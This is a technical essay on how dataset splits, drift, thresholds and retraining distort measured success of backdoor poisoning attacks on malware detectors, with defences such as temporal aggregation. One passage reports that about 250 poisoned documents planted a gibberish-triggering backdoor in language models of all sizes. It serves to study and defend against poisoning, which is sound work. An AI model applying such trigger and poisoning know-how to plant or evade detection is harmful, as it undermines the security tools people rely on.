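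The causes can still be at least partly separated under a time-ordered split. A clean counterpart of the detector, tested on the same later files, would show how many get through without the poison. Detectors can also miss malware when there is no drift. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, the random test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. With no attack and no drift, the ordinary detector recognised 5,330 of them, missing 10 per cent, and a version hardened against attack recognised 4,108, missing 31 per cent. The paper left these misses out of its success rate, a decision separate from how to split the data.

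The trigger-only effect also persists under a random split. One of the defences in the Jigsaw Puzzle supplement searches for a small set of features that, when added to malware, makes a model classify it as benign. It found such sets in clean detectors too. Each had 21 features, about the size of many Jigsaw Puzzle triggers, and worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

The Jigsaw Puzzle triggers may not have worked that way. Leadbolt's trigger hid only 8.7 per cent of other malware, far less than a general disguise should have. Cussul's hid 66.3 per cent, so the possibility is harder to dismiss there. Running the clean detector on the triggered files would have settled whether either trigger was a general disguise.

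### Relatives on both sides of the split

*Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features* (2015) notes that most unique malware files are altered copies of older ones, generated automatically to get past detectors that look for known files. A random split scatters these copies across the training and test sets, so a high score may mean only that the detector recognises slightly changed versions of its training files.

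The same study split its files by compilation date. Detection fell from 95.2 to 67.7 per cent, with the false alarm rate held at 0.1 per cent, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020). That fall combines the loss of close relatives with everything else that changed after the cutoff, so it does not measure leakage separately. *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022) reports accuracy well above 95 per cent at classifying malware by family under a random split, and attributes it to easily identified features that do not generalise over time.

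Text data have the same problem. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (Mu, Jin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of tweets, found pairs that became identical after routine cleaning and landed on opposite sides of random splits. On one dataset, a language model adapted to COVID-19 texts scored 85.0 per cent under a random split and 80.4 per cent under a time-ordered one. A random split does not always raise scores, since on two of the five datasets the choice of split made almost no difference. On those two, the training and test vocabularies overlapped about equally under both splits.

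All of this concerns how well a clean model performs. Relatives in the training set also affect an attack's measured results in at least two ways. They help the clean counterpart recognise the test files, which reduces baseline misses. They may also weaken the poison's effect, because the triggered test file resembles training files labelled as malware. The invented numbers below show what can happen, assuming that the poison never causes the detector to catch a file that the clean counterpart misses.

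| Relatives in the training set | Clean counterpart misses | Poison gets through, of the rest | Raw success rate | Poison effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% | 86% | 56 points |
| Present, without resisting the poison | 10% | 80% | 82% | 72 points |
| Present, and resisting the poison | 10% | 60% | 64% | 54 points |

The raw success rate is lower in both cases with relatives than without them. The poison effect rises in one case and falls slightly in the other. Whether leakage exaggerates an attack therefore depends on the measure of success. If the trigger alone has no effect, the third column gives the filtered success rate, which leakage either lowers or leaves unchanged.

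The closest direct test is in the Jigsaw Puzzle supplement. A defender may well have collected older variants of the attacker's malware, so Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of the protected family's apps, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malware, to the detector's training set. The attack's success rate fell from 92.7 to 88.1 per cent for Leadbolt and from 95.4 to 88.5 per cent for Tencentprotect. For Mobisec it rose from 97.9 to 99.6 per cent, although the supplement describes the result as a reduction.

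The triggers also differed from those in the main experiment. Tencentprotect's trigger, for example, grew from 23 features to 32, so the extra relatives were not the only change. Two modest falls and a small rise are weak evidence that relatives counteract the poison.

The main experiment probably kept the protected family out of training, since this test would have had little point if the detector had already trained on most of these apps. That might explain the dip in F1 for Kuguo, because a detector that has never trained on the largest family should miss more of it. If the protected family was held out, the headline success rates describe families that were new to the detector, and the random split put related apps in both the training and test sets only for the other malware.

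Yang and colleagues measured the average distance between apps and found that, in all ten families, members were closer to one another than to other malware. The gap was wide for Kuguo (5.1 against 8.4) and narrow for Youmi (7.9 against 8.2). Each feature is either present or absent, so the squared distance between two apps is the number of features on which they differ. Even in Mobisec, where the average distance was 4.65, a typical pair differs on about 20 features, and the average malicious app has only 50. Most pairs within a family are therefore related but not near-copies, though a family could still contain clusters of copies that the average doesn't reveal.

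Such clusters would also make the success rate look more certain than it is, though they would not bias it. If a backdoor works on one copy, it will probably work on the rest, so a thousand test files may amount to a few dozen independent trials. Training the detector five times with the same trigger does not fix this, because the malware stays the same across runs.

### Training files newer than the test file

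Under a random split, on average about half of the training set is newer than a test file, because two files drawn at random are equally likely to come in either order. Kan and colleagues object that this gives the detector knowledge of the future, which inflates its score.

Under a random split, a clean detector trains on later versions of a malware family and on later benign software, so it should miss fewer files than a detector in use when those files appeared. Baseline misses fall, and the raw success rate of an attack tends to fall with them.

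A random split also affects the dates of the poison. In the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments, the attacker's benign apps were a random sample of the benign training apps, so they were spread over the same 22 months as the rest of the data. Some were newer than the malware they helped to hide. A real attacker has to get the poison into the training set before releasing the malware, and benign software may change in between. Poison from every month trains the detector to associate the trigger with benign apps from every month, including the test file's month. This probably raises the measured success of the attack.

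Newer malware in the training set and newer poison probably have opposite effects on the raw success rate. Yang and colleagues did not vary the dates of either, so their results cannot show which effect is larger. The effect of the poison's dates would be easy to test by keeping the number of poisoned files fixed, taking them all from the first few months, and checking whether the backdoor still works on malware from the last few months.

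### An attacker who knows the test period

The attacker also needs data to design the trigger. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues let the attacker use the detector's whole training set, which they described as the best case for the attack. They had split the apps at random, so the training set covered the same months as the test set, and the attacker knew what benign apps and rival malware would look like at the time of the attack.

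They then limited the attacker to a fraction of the training set. A 10 per cent sample contained, on average, apps from only 98 of the 400 families.

| Family | Attacker has all training data | Attacker has 20% | Attacker has 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 77.7% | 75.0% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 90.6% | 49.4% |

Giving the attacker less data weakened the attack in every case, sometimes by a lot. But these samples were also random, so the attacker had fewer apps from the same months. An attacker in mid-2015 would instead have had plenty of apps but none from 2016. The table doesn't show how much that would affect the attack.

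Another of their tests suggests that it could. The attacker designed the trigger on one type of model, and the defender trained another. With 0.1 per cent poison, success stayed at 92.2 per cent for Mobisec but fell to 20.2 per cent for Leadbolt and 12.6 per cent for Tencentprotect. Raising the poison to 0.5 per cent brought those two back to between 75 and 80 per cent. Some triggers evidently fit the attacker's model so closely that they barely work on a different one, and a trigger may fit a particular period just as closely.

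The trigger may also be fitted to the particular files used to test it. The attacker computes it using the protected family's apps, and the success rate covers that same family, with no stated division between apps for designing the trigger and apps for testing it. This is realistic for malware the attacker has already written, but not for the next version. Of the three leaks, this one is most likely to exaggerate the attack whichever measure a researcher uses. Only the separate test on malware from 2017 to 2020 uses test files that are later than the attacker's data.

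*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* calls a random split the hardest setting for an attacker, because a detector is likely to be more confident about files that resemble its training data. This is reasonable for attacks on a detector that is already trained. In poisoning, the resemblance also helps the attacker, who can design the trigger and place the poison using data from the same period as the test files. Whether the detector or the attacker gains more probably varies by attack.

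### Measuring leakage and drift separately

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, separated leakage from drift by adding a step between the random and the time-ordered split. Their study is about detecting attacks on electricity grids rather than poisoning, and this comparison used untampered training data, but the method does not depend on the subject.

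The data are 1,529 half-second windows cut from recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements. The detector classified each window as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack. Neighbouring windows are nearly alike, as are variants of one malware program, so shuffling the windows before splitting puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six classes.

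| Protocol | How it divides the windows | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | At random | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Time-blocked | In unbroken stretches of time, with later stretches allowed in training | 0.93 ± 0.06 |
| Rolling origin | Trains on everything before a cutoff and tests on the next 15%, for eight cutoffs | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Final hold-out | Trains on the first 75% and tests on the last 25% | 0.80 |

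Time-blocking keeps neighbours together but still lets the detector train on later data, so the drop of 0.03 from the shuffled score is an estimate of leakage alone. Testing only on later windows adds drift, which lowers the score by a further 0.05 on the rolling-origin average and 0.13 on the final quarter. Hoque and colleagues conclude that drift matters more than leakage here.

The estimate of leakage is uncertain because the time-blocked scores varied by twice as much as the drop. The evidence for drift is stronger. Rolling-origin scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 and tended to fall at later cutoffs, even though the detector then had more training data, so a shortage of data cannot be the main reason for the decline.

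Both estimates are limited because each class comes from a separate recording that lasted only minutes. The detector could have learned to tell the recordings apart instead of the attacks, and dividing each recording by time does not prevent that. Hoque and colleagues point this out and treat their scores as an upper bound. Malware researchers run a similar risk if they collect benign and malicious files from different sources.

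Shuffling also changed which model looked best. Hoque and colleagues compared five types of model, and all of them scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower under rolling-origin testing. A network that reads each window together with the four before it dropped the most, from 0.99 and first place under shuffling to 0.87 and third place under rolling-origin testing. It was the model best able to use neighbouring windows, so it gained the most from near-copies in its training set. A ranking of poisoning attacks could change in the same way if some attacks rely more than others on files closely related to the test files.

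For malware, the equivalent middle step would keep each cluster of near-identical files on one side of the split while still mixing files from different months. A researcher would train a poisoned detector and a clean one under all three splits, with training sets of the same size. The change in the poison effect from the random split to the clustered one would measure leakage, and the change from the clustered split to the time-ordered one would mostly measure drift. Keeping whole families together would separate too much, because every family in the test would then be new to the detector. That is itself a form of drift, and a detector in use has often trained on earlier members of the families it meets.

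## What a time-ordered split adds and what it confuses

A detector in use can train only on files that already exist, so a time-ordered split matches real use more closely than a random one does. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) set out rules for such tests in the first version of *TESSERACT*, and Kan and colleagues later extended the work to more data. Both versions measure how well detectors perform without poisoning, and they make a strong case for time-ordered testing for that purpose, but the results of the same tests are harder to interpret when there is an attack.

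### The TESSERACT constraints

*TESSERACT* sets three constraints. Every training file must be older than every test file. Within each test period, usually a month, the benign files and the malware must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its real-world share, which both versions put at about 10 per cent for Android.

The constraint on dates prevents a detector from scoring well just by telling old apps from new ones. If all the malware in a collection is older than the benign software, a detector can separate the two by recognising functions that Android added in between. A random split does not prevent this, so Pendlebury and colleagues argue that even researchers who want to exclude drift must match the dates and the class proportions.

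An unrealistically high proportion of malware can hide nearly all of the decline in F1 that a time-ordered split would otherwise reveal. In a test set that is 90 per cent malware, a detector that flags every file has an F1 of 0.95. Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested two published Android detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, at that proportion. Moving from cross-validation to a time-ordered split lowered F1 only from 0.98 to 0.94 for Drebin and from 0.97 to 0.96 for MaMaDroid. With 10 per cent malware, the same change lowered F1 from 0.91 to 0.58 for Drebin and from 0.83 to 0.32 for MaMaDroid.

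### Area under time

A time-ordered test produces a score for each month, and *TESSERACT* condenses these into one number called area under time (AUT). If f(xₖ) is the score in month k and there are N months, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2

The AUT is found by averaging the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averaging the results. If a detector's F1 is 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in four successive months, the neighbouring averages are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.50, so the AUT is 0.60. A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

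AUT does not show whether the scores rose or fell. A detector that improved from 0.5 to 0.9 by the same steps would also have an AUT of 0.60. Kan and colleagues therefore also calculate AUT over shorter windows. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over four years, but 0.72 in the first year of testing, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two.

AUT can be computed for any monthly score, including the miss rates of a poisoned detector and its clean counterpart. It is a weighted average with fixed weights, so the AUT of the raw success rate is the sum of the AUTs of the baseline misses, the trigger-only effect and the poison effect. The filtered success rate cannot be split up this way, because its denominator changes from month to month.

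### How far detector scores fell

Both versions of *TESSERACT* trained detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on later apps. The 2019 version used 129,728 apps and tested up to the end of 2016. The extended version used 259,230 and tested up to the end of 2018. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin.

| Version | Detector | F1 under cross-validation | AUT of F1 | Months tested |
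|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 | 24 |
| 2019 | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 | 24 |
| Extended | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.50 | 48 |
| Extended | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.49 | 48 |

MaMaDroid's published F1 had been as high as 0.99, in a test where 86 per cent of the apps were malware.

The length of the test also affected which detector looked better. In the 2019 version, the neural network was more robust to drift than Drebin. In the extended version, the neural network still led over the first two years, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.61, but the two were level over four years. A ranking of attacks could likewise depend on the lag.

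Newer data shows the decline too. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) applied the same constraints to 159,839 Android apps from 2021 to 2023, training on the first year. The best AUT among three conventionally trained detectors was about 0.64 with Drebin's features and only about 0.34 with a much smaller set of features. Working out how much of the shortfall is drift requires comparing the AUT with a score from the training period, since a detector may do badly from the first month of testing.

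Kan and colleagues found much less decline outside Android. A detector of malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks, though that may have been too short a period for drift to appear. A Windows malware detector had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months on EMBER, a public dataset of features from program files. Its F1 dropped after January 2018 and then leveled off.

That drop is hard to attribute to drift alone. Elastic, the company that distributes EMBER, warns that EMBER's creators selected the 2017 and 2018 files by different criteria and chose the 2018 files to be harder to classify. The score drops exactly where the criteria change, and a time-ordered split cannot distinguish a change in malware from a change in collection methods.

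### Baseline misses and the lag

The rise in missed malware is the part of the decline that matters most for an attack. In Kan and colleagues' tests, the clean Drebin detector missed a monthly average of 51 per cent of malware over the first two years and 61 per cent over all four, which implies about 70 per cent over the last two.

Suppose a researcher tests a backdoor on that detector, using the last two years of data, and neither the poison nor the trigger has any effect. The raw success rate would still be about 70 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for a strong attack. A perfect backdoor would raise the rate by only 30 points, to 100 per cent, so the raw rate alone would make the two attacks look much more alike than they are.

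Even without poisoning, a detector can miss many samples from a new family that appears soon after the training data was collected. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained network intrusion detectors on normal traffic and several families of attack, leaving out one family at a time. A random forest detected 76.2 per cent of the attacks from the missing family on average, and a small convolutional neural network detected 25.8 per cent. Both detected at least 99.9 per cent of attacks from families they had trained on. If a time-ordered test set contains a new family, much of a poisoning attack's apparent success may come from that family alone.

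Drift can also make poisoning look more damaging to ordinary performance than it is. *SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of text-message spam, measured drift and poisoning in separate experiments. A filter trained on a widely used collection from 2012 initially caught 99.03 per cent of spam, but it caught less than 80 per cent of spam from 2018 to 2023, without any poisoning. In the poisoning experiments, attacks meant to degrade the filter generally lowered the share of spam it caught by at most 1.6 per cent when less than 5 per cent of the data was poisoned.

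Someone comparing a clean filter on old messages with a poisoned filter on new ones might blame the poison for all of a 20-point fall. One *SpamDam* result cannot simply be subtracted from the other, because they come from different experiments. The newer messages also came from a different source, Twitter and Weibo posts complaining about spam, so even the 20-point fall may not be entirely due to time. Separate experiments also cannot show whether an ageing filter is easier to poison than a fresh one.

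Li and colleagues also tested a backdoor with the opposite aim of getting legitimate messages blocked. The attacker reports spam containing a pattern that also occurs in, say, a bank's messages. The attack reached a success rate of 54.12 per cent when 1 per cent of the spam messages were poisoned. The baseline here is the share of the bank's messages that a clean filter would block. Drift could inflate the measured success rate if it made the filter block more legitimate messages, but not if it made the filter miss more spam.

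### A trigger can change its meaning

A trigger consists of feature values, and those values can become more or less common in benign software over time. Suppose the trigger includes a version number in a program's header that was rare when the attacker chose it. A year later, a new compiler may have made that number standard.

This does not change how an already trained detector treats a given triggered file. But if the owners train a new detector on the newer files, even its clean counterpart will learn to associate the number with benign software, and more triggered malware will get past it. The trigger-only effect then grows and the poison effect shrinks, although the raw success rate may stay the same.

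Malware authors may also adopt the new compiler. A backdoored detector could then start classifying ordinary malware as benign because it happens to contain the trigger. This would raise the detector's miss rate on malware without a deliberately added trigger, so a backdoor that affected few files when the attacker planted it would look like general damage to the detector.

If the value instead disappears from benign software, the poisoned files may become easier to find. In Severi and colleagues' tests of defences, an algorithm that looks for unusual files removed all 6,000 poisoned files from the training set when the attacker had picked the trigger's values separately. It removed only 204 in one test and 175 in another when the attacker had copied a combination already common in benign programs. A trigger that relies on resembling benign software could therefore lose that protection as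 the software changes, though Severi and colleagues did not test this over time.

### The attacker's data age too

A time-ordered split has one cutoff, but an attack involves at least three dates: when the attacker collects files and designs the trigger, when the victim trains the detector, and when the attacker releases the malware. The split guarantees that the training data are older than the test files, but it does not constrain the age of the attacker's data.

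In practice the attacker's data should be older than the newest training data, because designing the trigger and getting the poisoned files into the training set takes time. In their main experiments, Severi and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's own training set, so the attacker's knowledge was as recent as the detector's. Another test reduced the attacker's data to 20 per cent of that set without making it older, and the result changed by about 4 percentage points.

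If an attack weakens under a time-ordered split, the trigger may have been out of date, the malware may have changed, or the clean detector may already have missed most of the files. Changing the age of the attacker's data while keeping the training and test sets fixed would isolate the effect of an outdated trigger.

### The early malware backdoor results

Severi and colleagues tested their backdoor on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. In the Windows tests below, the attacker could change features freely. LightGBM is a method that combines many decision trees.

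| Data | Detector | Poison, share of training data | Features in the trigger | Filtered success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (EMBER) | LightGBM | 1% | 8 | over 97% |
| Windows (EMBER) | Neural network | 1% | 32 | 95.0% |
| Windows (EMBER) | Neural network | 1% | 128 | 99.3% |
| PDF (Contagio) | Random forest | 1.5% | 30 | 78.9% |
| Android (Drebin) | Linear classifier | 2% | 30 | 57.1% |

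With 1,500 poisoned files, equal to 0.25 per cent of EMBER's labelled training data, the best attack got more than half of the malware past LightGBM. The poison changed LightGBM's accuracy on clean test files by less than 0.1 per cent on average and raised its false alarm rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The attack was weaker when the trigger had to work in real Windows programs. With 1 per cent poison and only the 17 features that Severi and colleagues' tool could set, success against LightGBM ranged from 17 to 44 per cent, depending on how the attacker chose the trigger. Doubling the poison brought success back to about the level of the unrestricted attack. Adding the trigger also broke some programs. In a test of 100 malware files, 61 to 66 per cent of those the tool could alter still did their malicious work. A broken program that gets past the detector counts as a success in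 the attack's success rates, though it would be useless to the attacker.

### Which split EMBER uses

The Windows results came from a time-ordered test. *EMBER* (2018) supplies a training set of 600,000 labelled files and a test set of 200,000. According to Kan and colleagues, the original EMBER evaluation meets their first two constraints, so the training files are older than the test files. Severi and colleagues used the first version of EMBER, whose files date from 2017, so the test files were less than a year newer than the training files.

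The test nevertheless contained little visible drift, since the clean detectors missed fewer than 2 per cent of the malware. This may be partly because EMBER counts a file as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines flag it, whereas the Android studies required four. Malware that 40 engines recognise is probably easier to detect than most new malware. The results show that a backdoor can work on files newer than the training data, but not that it would still work after the kind of decline measured on Android.

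Comparisons with randomly split studies need care for the same reason. Yang and colleagues also attacked Windows malware detectors and evaluated the attack on a random split, but it would be a mistake to attribute any difference between their results and those of Severi and colleagues to the split. Yang and colleagues' attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, had the harder task of protecting only one malware family, and the two studies used different files, triggers and detectors.

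Another difference is that half of EMBER's labelled files are malware, in both the training and test sets. LightGBM's clean F1 of 0.986 depends on that balance. With the same error rates, its F1 would be about 0.944 on a test set that was 10 per cent malware. The attack's success rate would not change, because it counts only malware.

The balance of the training set can change how much malware a detector misses before any poisoning. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training set from about 10 to 55 per cent by removing benign apps, its average miss rate over the first two years fell from 51 to 31 per cent. False alarms rose from 596 to 2,970. A detector trained on balanced data may therefore have fewer baseline misses than one trained on realistic proportions, which leaves more malware for the poison to affect.

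Class balance also changes what a poisoning rate means. In a clean-label attack all the poison is benign, so poisoning 1 per cent of EMBER's training data means poisoning about 2 per cent of its benign files. The Android collection is almost 96 per cent benign, so poisoning 2 per cent of its data also means poisoning about 2 per cent of its benign files. The two attacks in the table therefore poison nearly the same share of the benign class, although one poisons twice the share of the training data.

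### A robustness test under both splits

Zaro ran the same evasion attacks under a random and a time-ordered split. The attacks target detectors that are already trained, so they involve no poisoning. The results show only that the choice of split can change a robustness score.

The data are summaries of network connections recorded over five days. Zaro altered features that an attacker could control, such as packet size and timing, at most roughly doubling a typical feature. The robustness score is the share of altered attacks that a detector still caught under the most effective alteration method tried. The convolutional network's score fell from 0.909 under the random split to 0.803 under the time-ordered one. The table shows the results for three detectors as miss rates. XGBoost, like LightGBM, combines many decision trees.

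| Detector | Split | Missed, unaltered attacks | Missed, altered attacks | Added by the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Random | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| Random forest | Time-ordered | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 points |
| XGBoost | Random | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2 points |
| XGBoost | Time-ordered | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 points |
| Convolutional network | Random | 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.0 points |
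| Convolutional network | Time-ordered | 3.8% | 19.7% | 15.9 points |

The convolutional network's miss rate on altered attacks rose by 10.6 points on later traffic. About 3.7 of those points were attacks it would have missed without the alterations. The other 6.9 came from the alterations, which did more harm than on earlier traffic. Poisoning might instead add fewer misses on later traffic, because a large rise in baseline misses leaves fewer detected attacks for the poison to affect.

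The time-ordered split in this study was mild. Zaro put the earliest 70 per cent of each family in the training set and the latest 30 per cent in the test set. No new families appeared in the test set, and training records from one family could be newer than test records from another, which *TESSERACT* would not allow. The random split also scattered records from the same attack session across both sets, so some of the difference between the two splits comes from losing this leakage rather than from drift.

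Severi and colleagues used only EMBER's supplied split for their Windows tests, so their results do not show how much the choice of split mattered for their backdoor.

### Thresholds and checkpoints

Even when the files are correctly ordered, later data can influence the result through choices the researcher makes after training, such as where to set the detection threshold. Most detectors give each file a score and flag it if the score exceeds this threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed malware.

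Lowering the false alarm rate can greatly increase baseline misses. *EMBER*'s original model detected about 93 per cent of malware with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). Severi and colleagues' clean LightGBM detector, trained on the same dataset, detected 98.3 per cent with a false alarm rate of 1.1 per cent. The model with the lower false alarm rate missed about four times as much malware.

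Thresholds also go out of date. Zaro set each detector's threshold on earlier traffic to flag 1 per cent of normal connections. On later traffic the three detectors flagged between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent. A researcher could restore the 1 per cent rate by adjusting the thresholds on the test data, but the owners of a deployed detector could not have done that in advance. The adjustment would also increase misses. If the researcher adjusted only the poisoned detector, the extra misses would look like an effect of the poison.

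*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save during training. Choosing the checkpoint that does best on the test period tunes the model to that period. In a poisoning study, reporting the checkpoint where the attack did best would also overstate the attack, because an attacker cannot choose when the victim stops training.

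They fix this by making both choices with validation data that is separate from the training data and predates the test period. They choose the checkpoint that best ranks validation attacks above normal activity, then set the threshold at the highest score of any benign validation record. The validation data does not always come after the training data, because strict ordering would sometimes leave too few attacks to choose a checkpoint or waste too much benign history.

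In a poisoning experiment, the poisoned detector and its clean counterpart should follow the same procedure. The validation data may also need protection, although Guerra and colleagues did not study poisoning. A threshold set at the highest benign score depends on a single record, so an attacker who could add one harmless but very unusual record to the validation data might raise the threshold for every record.

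Labels can also bring later knowledge into the training data. Guerra and colleagues keep programs in the training data even if those programs turn out to be part of an attack during the test period, since removing them would require knowing the future. Malware studies face a similar difficulty because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, which is one reason Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016. Settled verdicts are right for scoring test files, but if researchers also train on them, the detector learns from corrections that nobody had at the cutoff and will probably miss less malware than a real detector of that date would have. Training on the verdicts as they stood at the cutoff would avoid this.

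## Poisoning models that are retrained over time

A time-ordered split has a single cutoff date, which suits a detector that its owners train once, but most owners keep updating theirs. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three policies over 400 experiments: never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining only when a drift detector finds that the data have changed. The third policy gave much higher accuracy than never retraining and only slightly lower accuracy than retraining at regular intervals.

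An attacker might poison a malware detector's training data in January to plant a backdoor, then release the malware in December, after the owners have retrained the detector several times on newer files. By then the backdoor may have weakened, and the malware may have changed too.

### Three clocks

A test of such a detector involves three dates: when the poison entered the training data, when the owners last trained the detector, and when the test file appeared. Updates between the poisoning and the last training run may have weakened the backdoor. Drift adds baseline misses during the lag, which is the time from the last training run to the appearance of the test file. If a test uses a single cutoff and no updates, only the lag can vary.

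The invented miss rates below are for malware that carries the trigger. The first two rows reuse the figures from the earlier worked example, and the last two add an update.

| Poison enters | Last training | Test malware | Clean counterpart misses | Poisoned detector misses | Poison effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | January | January | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| January | January | June | 38% | 85% | 47 points |
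| January | June | June | 12% | 52% | 40 points |
| January | June | December | 36% | 66% | 30 points |

Updating the detector in June lowers the raw success rate on June malware from 85 to 52 per cent. Of that 33-point drop, 26 points come from the clean counterpart catching more new malware and only 7 from a smaller poison effect. The backdoor is still much weaker after the update. Before it, the clean counterpart caught 62 of every 100 malware files, and the poison let 47 of those 62 through. Afterwards, the clean counterpart caught 88, and the poison let 40 of them through.

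Between June and December the raw success rate rises from 52 to 66 per cent, although nobody has added poison or changed the detector. Drift accounts for the rise. On files that the clean counterpart catches, the backdoor works about as often in December (47 per cent) as in June (45 per cent). A researcher who saw only the raw rates might wrongly conclude that the backdoor had recovered.

These comparisons need a clean detector that receives the same updates, on the same new files, as the poisoned one. A clean detector that has not been updated since January would be the wrong baseline for a poisoned detector retrained in June.

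### What an update does to old poison

What happens to the poison depends on how the owners update the model. If they retrain from scratch on every file collected so far, the poison stays in the training set but makes up a shrinking share of it. If they retrain from scratch on only the last twelve months of files, the poison drops out after a year. If they fine-tune, meaning they continue training the existing model on new files, the poison leaves the training data immediately, but its effect on the model's weights may remain.

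A backdoor can stay effective even as poisoned samples become a smaller share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success.

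Malware detectors may behave differently, because they are much smaller and a clean-label attacker cannot choose the labels. But the result is a reason not to assume that a backdoor fades just because the owners keep adding clean files to the training set.

### Measuring an attack in months

A limit on the number of poisoned samples may not constrain an attacker realistically, because the attacker can often add more samples easily by posting more text online or posing as many users. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore limit the attack by time and let the attacker insert or remove any number of samples. Time limits are realistic when, for instance, the attacker has to place the poison just before someone takes a snapshot of web data.

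Every sample in their model carries a birth date, the date on which it became available for collection. They define two measures:

earliness = end of data collection − date of the earliest poisoned sample + 1

duration = date of the latest poisoned sample − date of the earliest poisoned sample + 1

If data collection ends in December and the poison dates from March to May, the earliness is 10 months and the duration is 3 months. Samples the attacker removed also count as poisoned.

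A model is temporally robust on a given input, up to a limit of τ months, if no attack within that limit can change its correct answer. The limit can apply to earliness (how long ago the attack began) or to duration (how long it lasted). An attack's duration is never longer than its earliness, so a model that withstands every attack lasting up to three months also withstands every attack that began in the last three months. The reverse is not true, because a three-month attack may have taken place years ago.

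All of this assumes that attackers cannot set birth dates directly. They can choose when to submit a sample, and they can make a clean sample look newer by blocking the original upload and submitting it later, but they cannot give a sample a date from before the attack began. The date when the collector first received the file would satisfy this assumption, but the compilation date in a Windows program's header would not, because whoever builds the program can write any date there.

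### A vote across months

Wang and Feizi also propose a defence, temporal aggregation. Each month the owners train only one new classifier, on the last n months of data, and reuse the older ones. They classify an input by a majority vote of the k most recent classifiers.

Suppose nine monthly malware detectors vote on a file, each trained on a single month of data. Eight vote malicious, and the second-oldest votes benign. An attack that began in the last three months could have affected only the three newest detectors. Even if all three would have voted benign without the attack, the vote would still have been 5 to 4 for malicious. An attack that began four months ago could have changed four votes, making the correct result 5 to 4 for benign, so the result is guaranteed only against attacks that began in the last three months.

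Training each detector on more months of data weakens the protection against short attacks. If each detector trains on n months, an attack lasting τ months can reach up to τ + n − 1 detectors, because their training periods overlap. If each of the nine detectors trained on three months of files, one month of poison could reach three of them, and two months could reach four. The same 8 to 1 vote would guarantee the answer only against attacks lasting one month. The limit on earliness would still be three months, since poison from the last three months cannot reach a detector trained before those months.

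To test the defence, Wang and Feizi used 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, published over 71 months from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to assign each headline to one of 41 categories. They tested on each month after the first 36 in turn, using a model trained only on earlier months. This rolling protocol lets drift build up but keeps the lag between training and test data short.

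Their score, the robust fraction, is the share of test headlines that the model classifies correctly and would still classify correctly after any attack within the limit. When the limit is zero, the score is ordinary accuracy, so any errors come from drift and the model's own weakness. The score falls further as the limit rises, and this additional drop is an upper bound on the harm that poison within the limit could do. The test needs no poisoned data because the votes alone determine how many detectors an attacker would have to reach.

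A classifier trained on the latest month alone had a baseline accuracy of 54.09 per cent. Training on twelve months lowered this slightly, to 53.15 per cent, but the effect varied widely between categories. The older data lowered accuracy on world news, where drift was strong, from 59.00 to 25.56 per cent, and raised accuracy on travel, where examples were scarce, from 52.30 to 62.26 per cent.

With 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of data, the vote lost little accuracy. For a sizeable share of the headlines, its answer was guaranteed not to change under attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Using more classifiers greatly extended these limits but slightly lowered accuracy.

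The drawback could be much greater for malware. If a family appeared ten months ago, at most 10 of the 24 detectors have seen it in training. Unless some of the other 14 recognise it because it resembles older malware, the majority will label it benign even without any poisoning. The defence limits the effect of poisoning by relying on older detectors, so it is likely to miss more malware when there is no attack.

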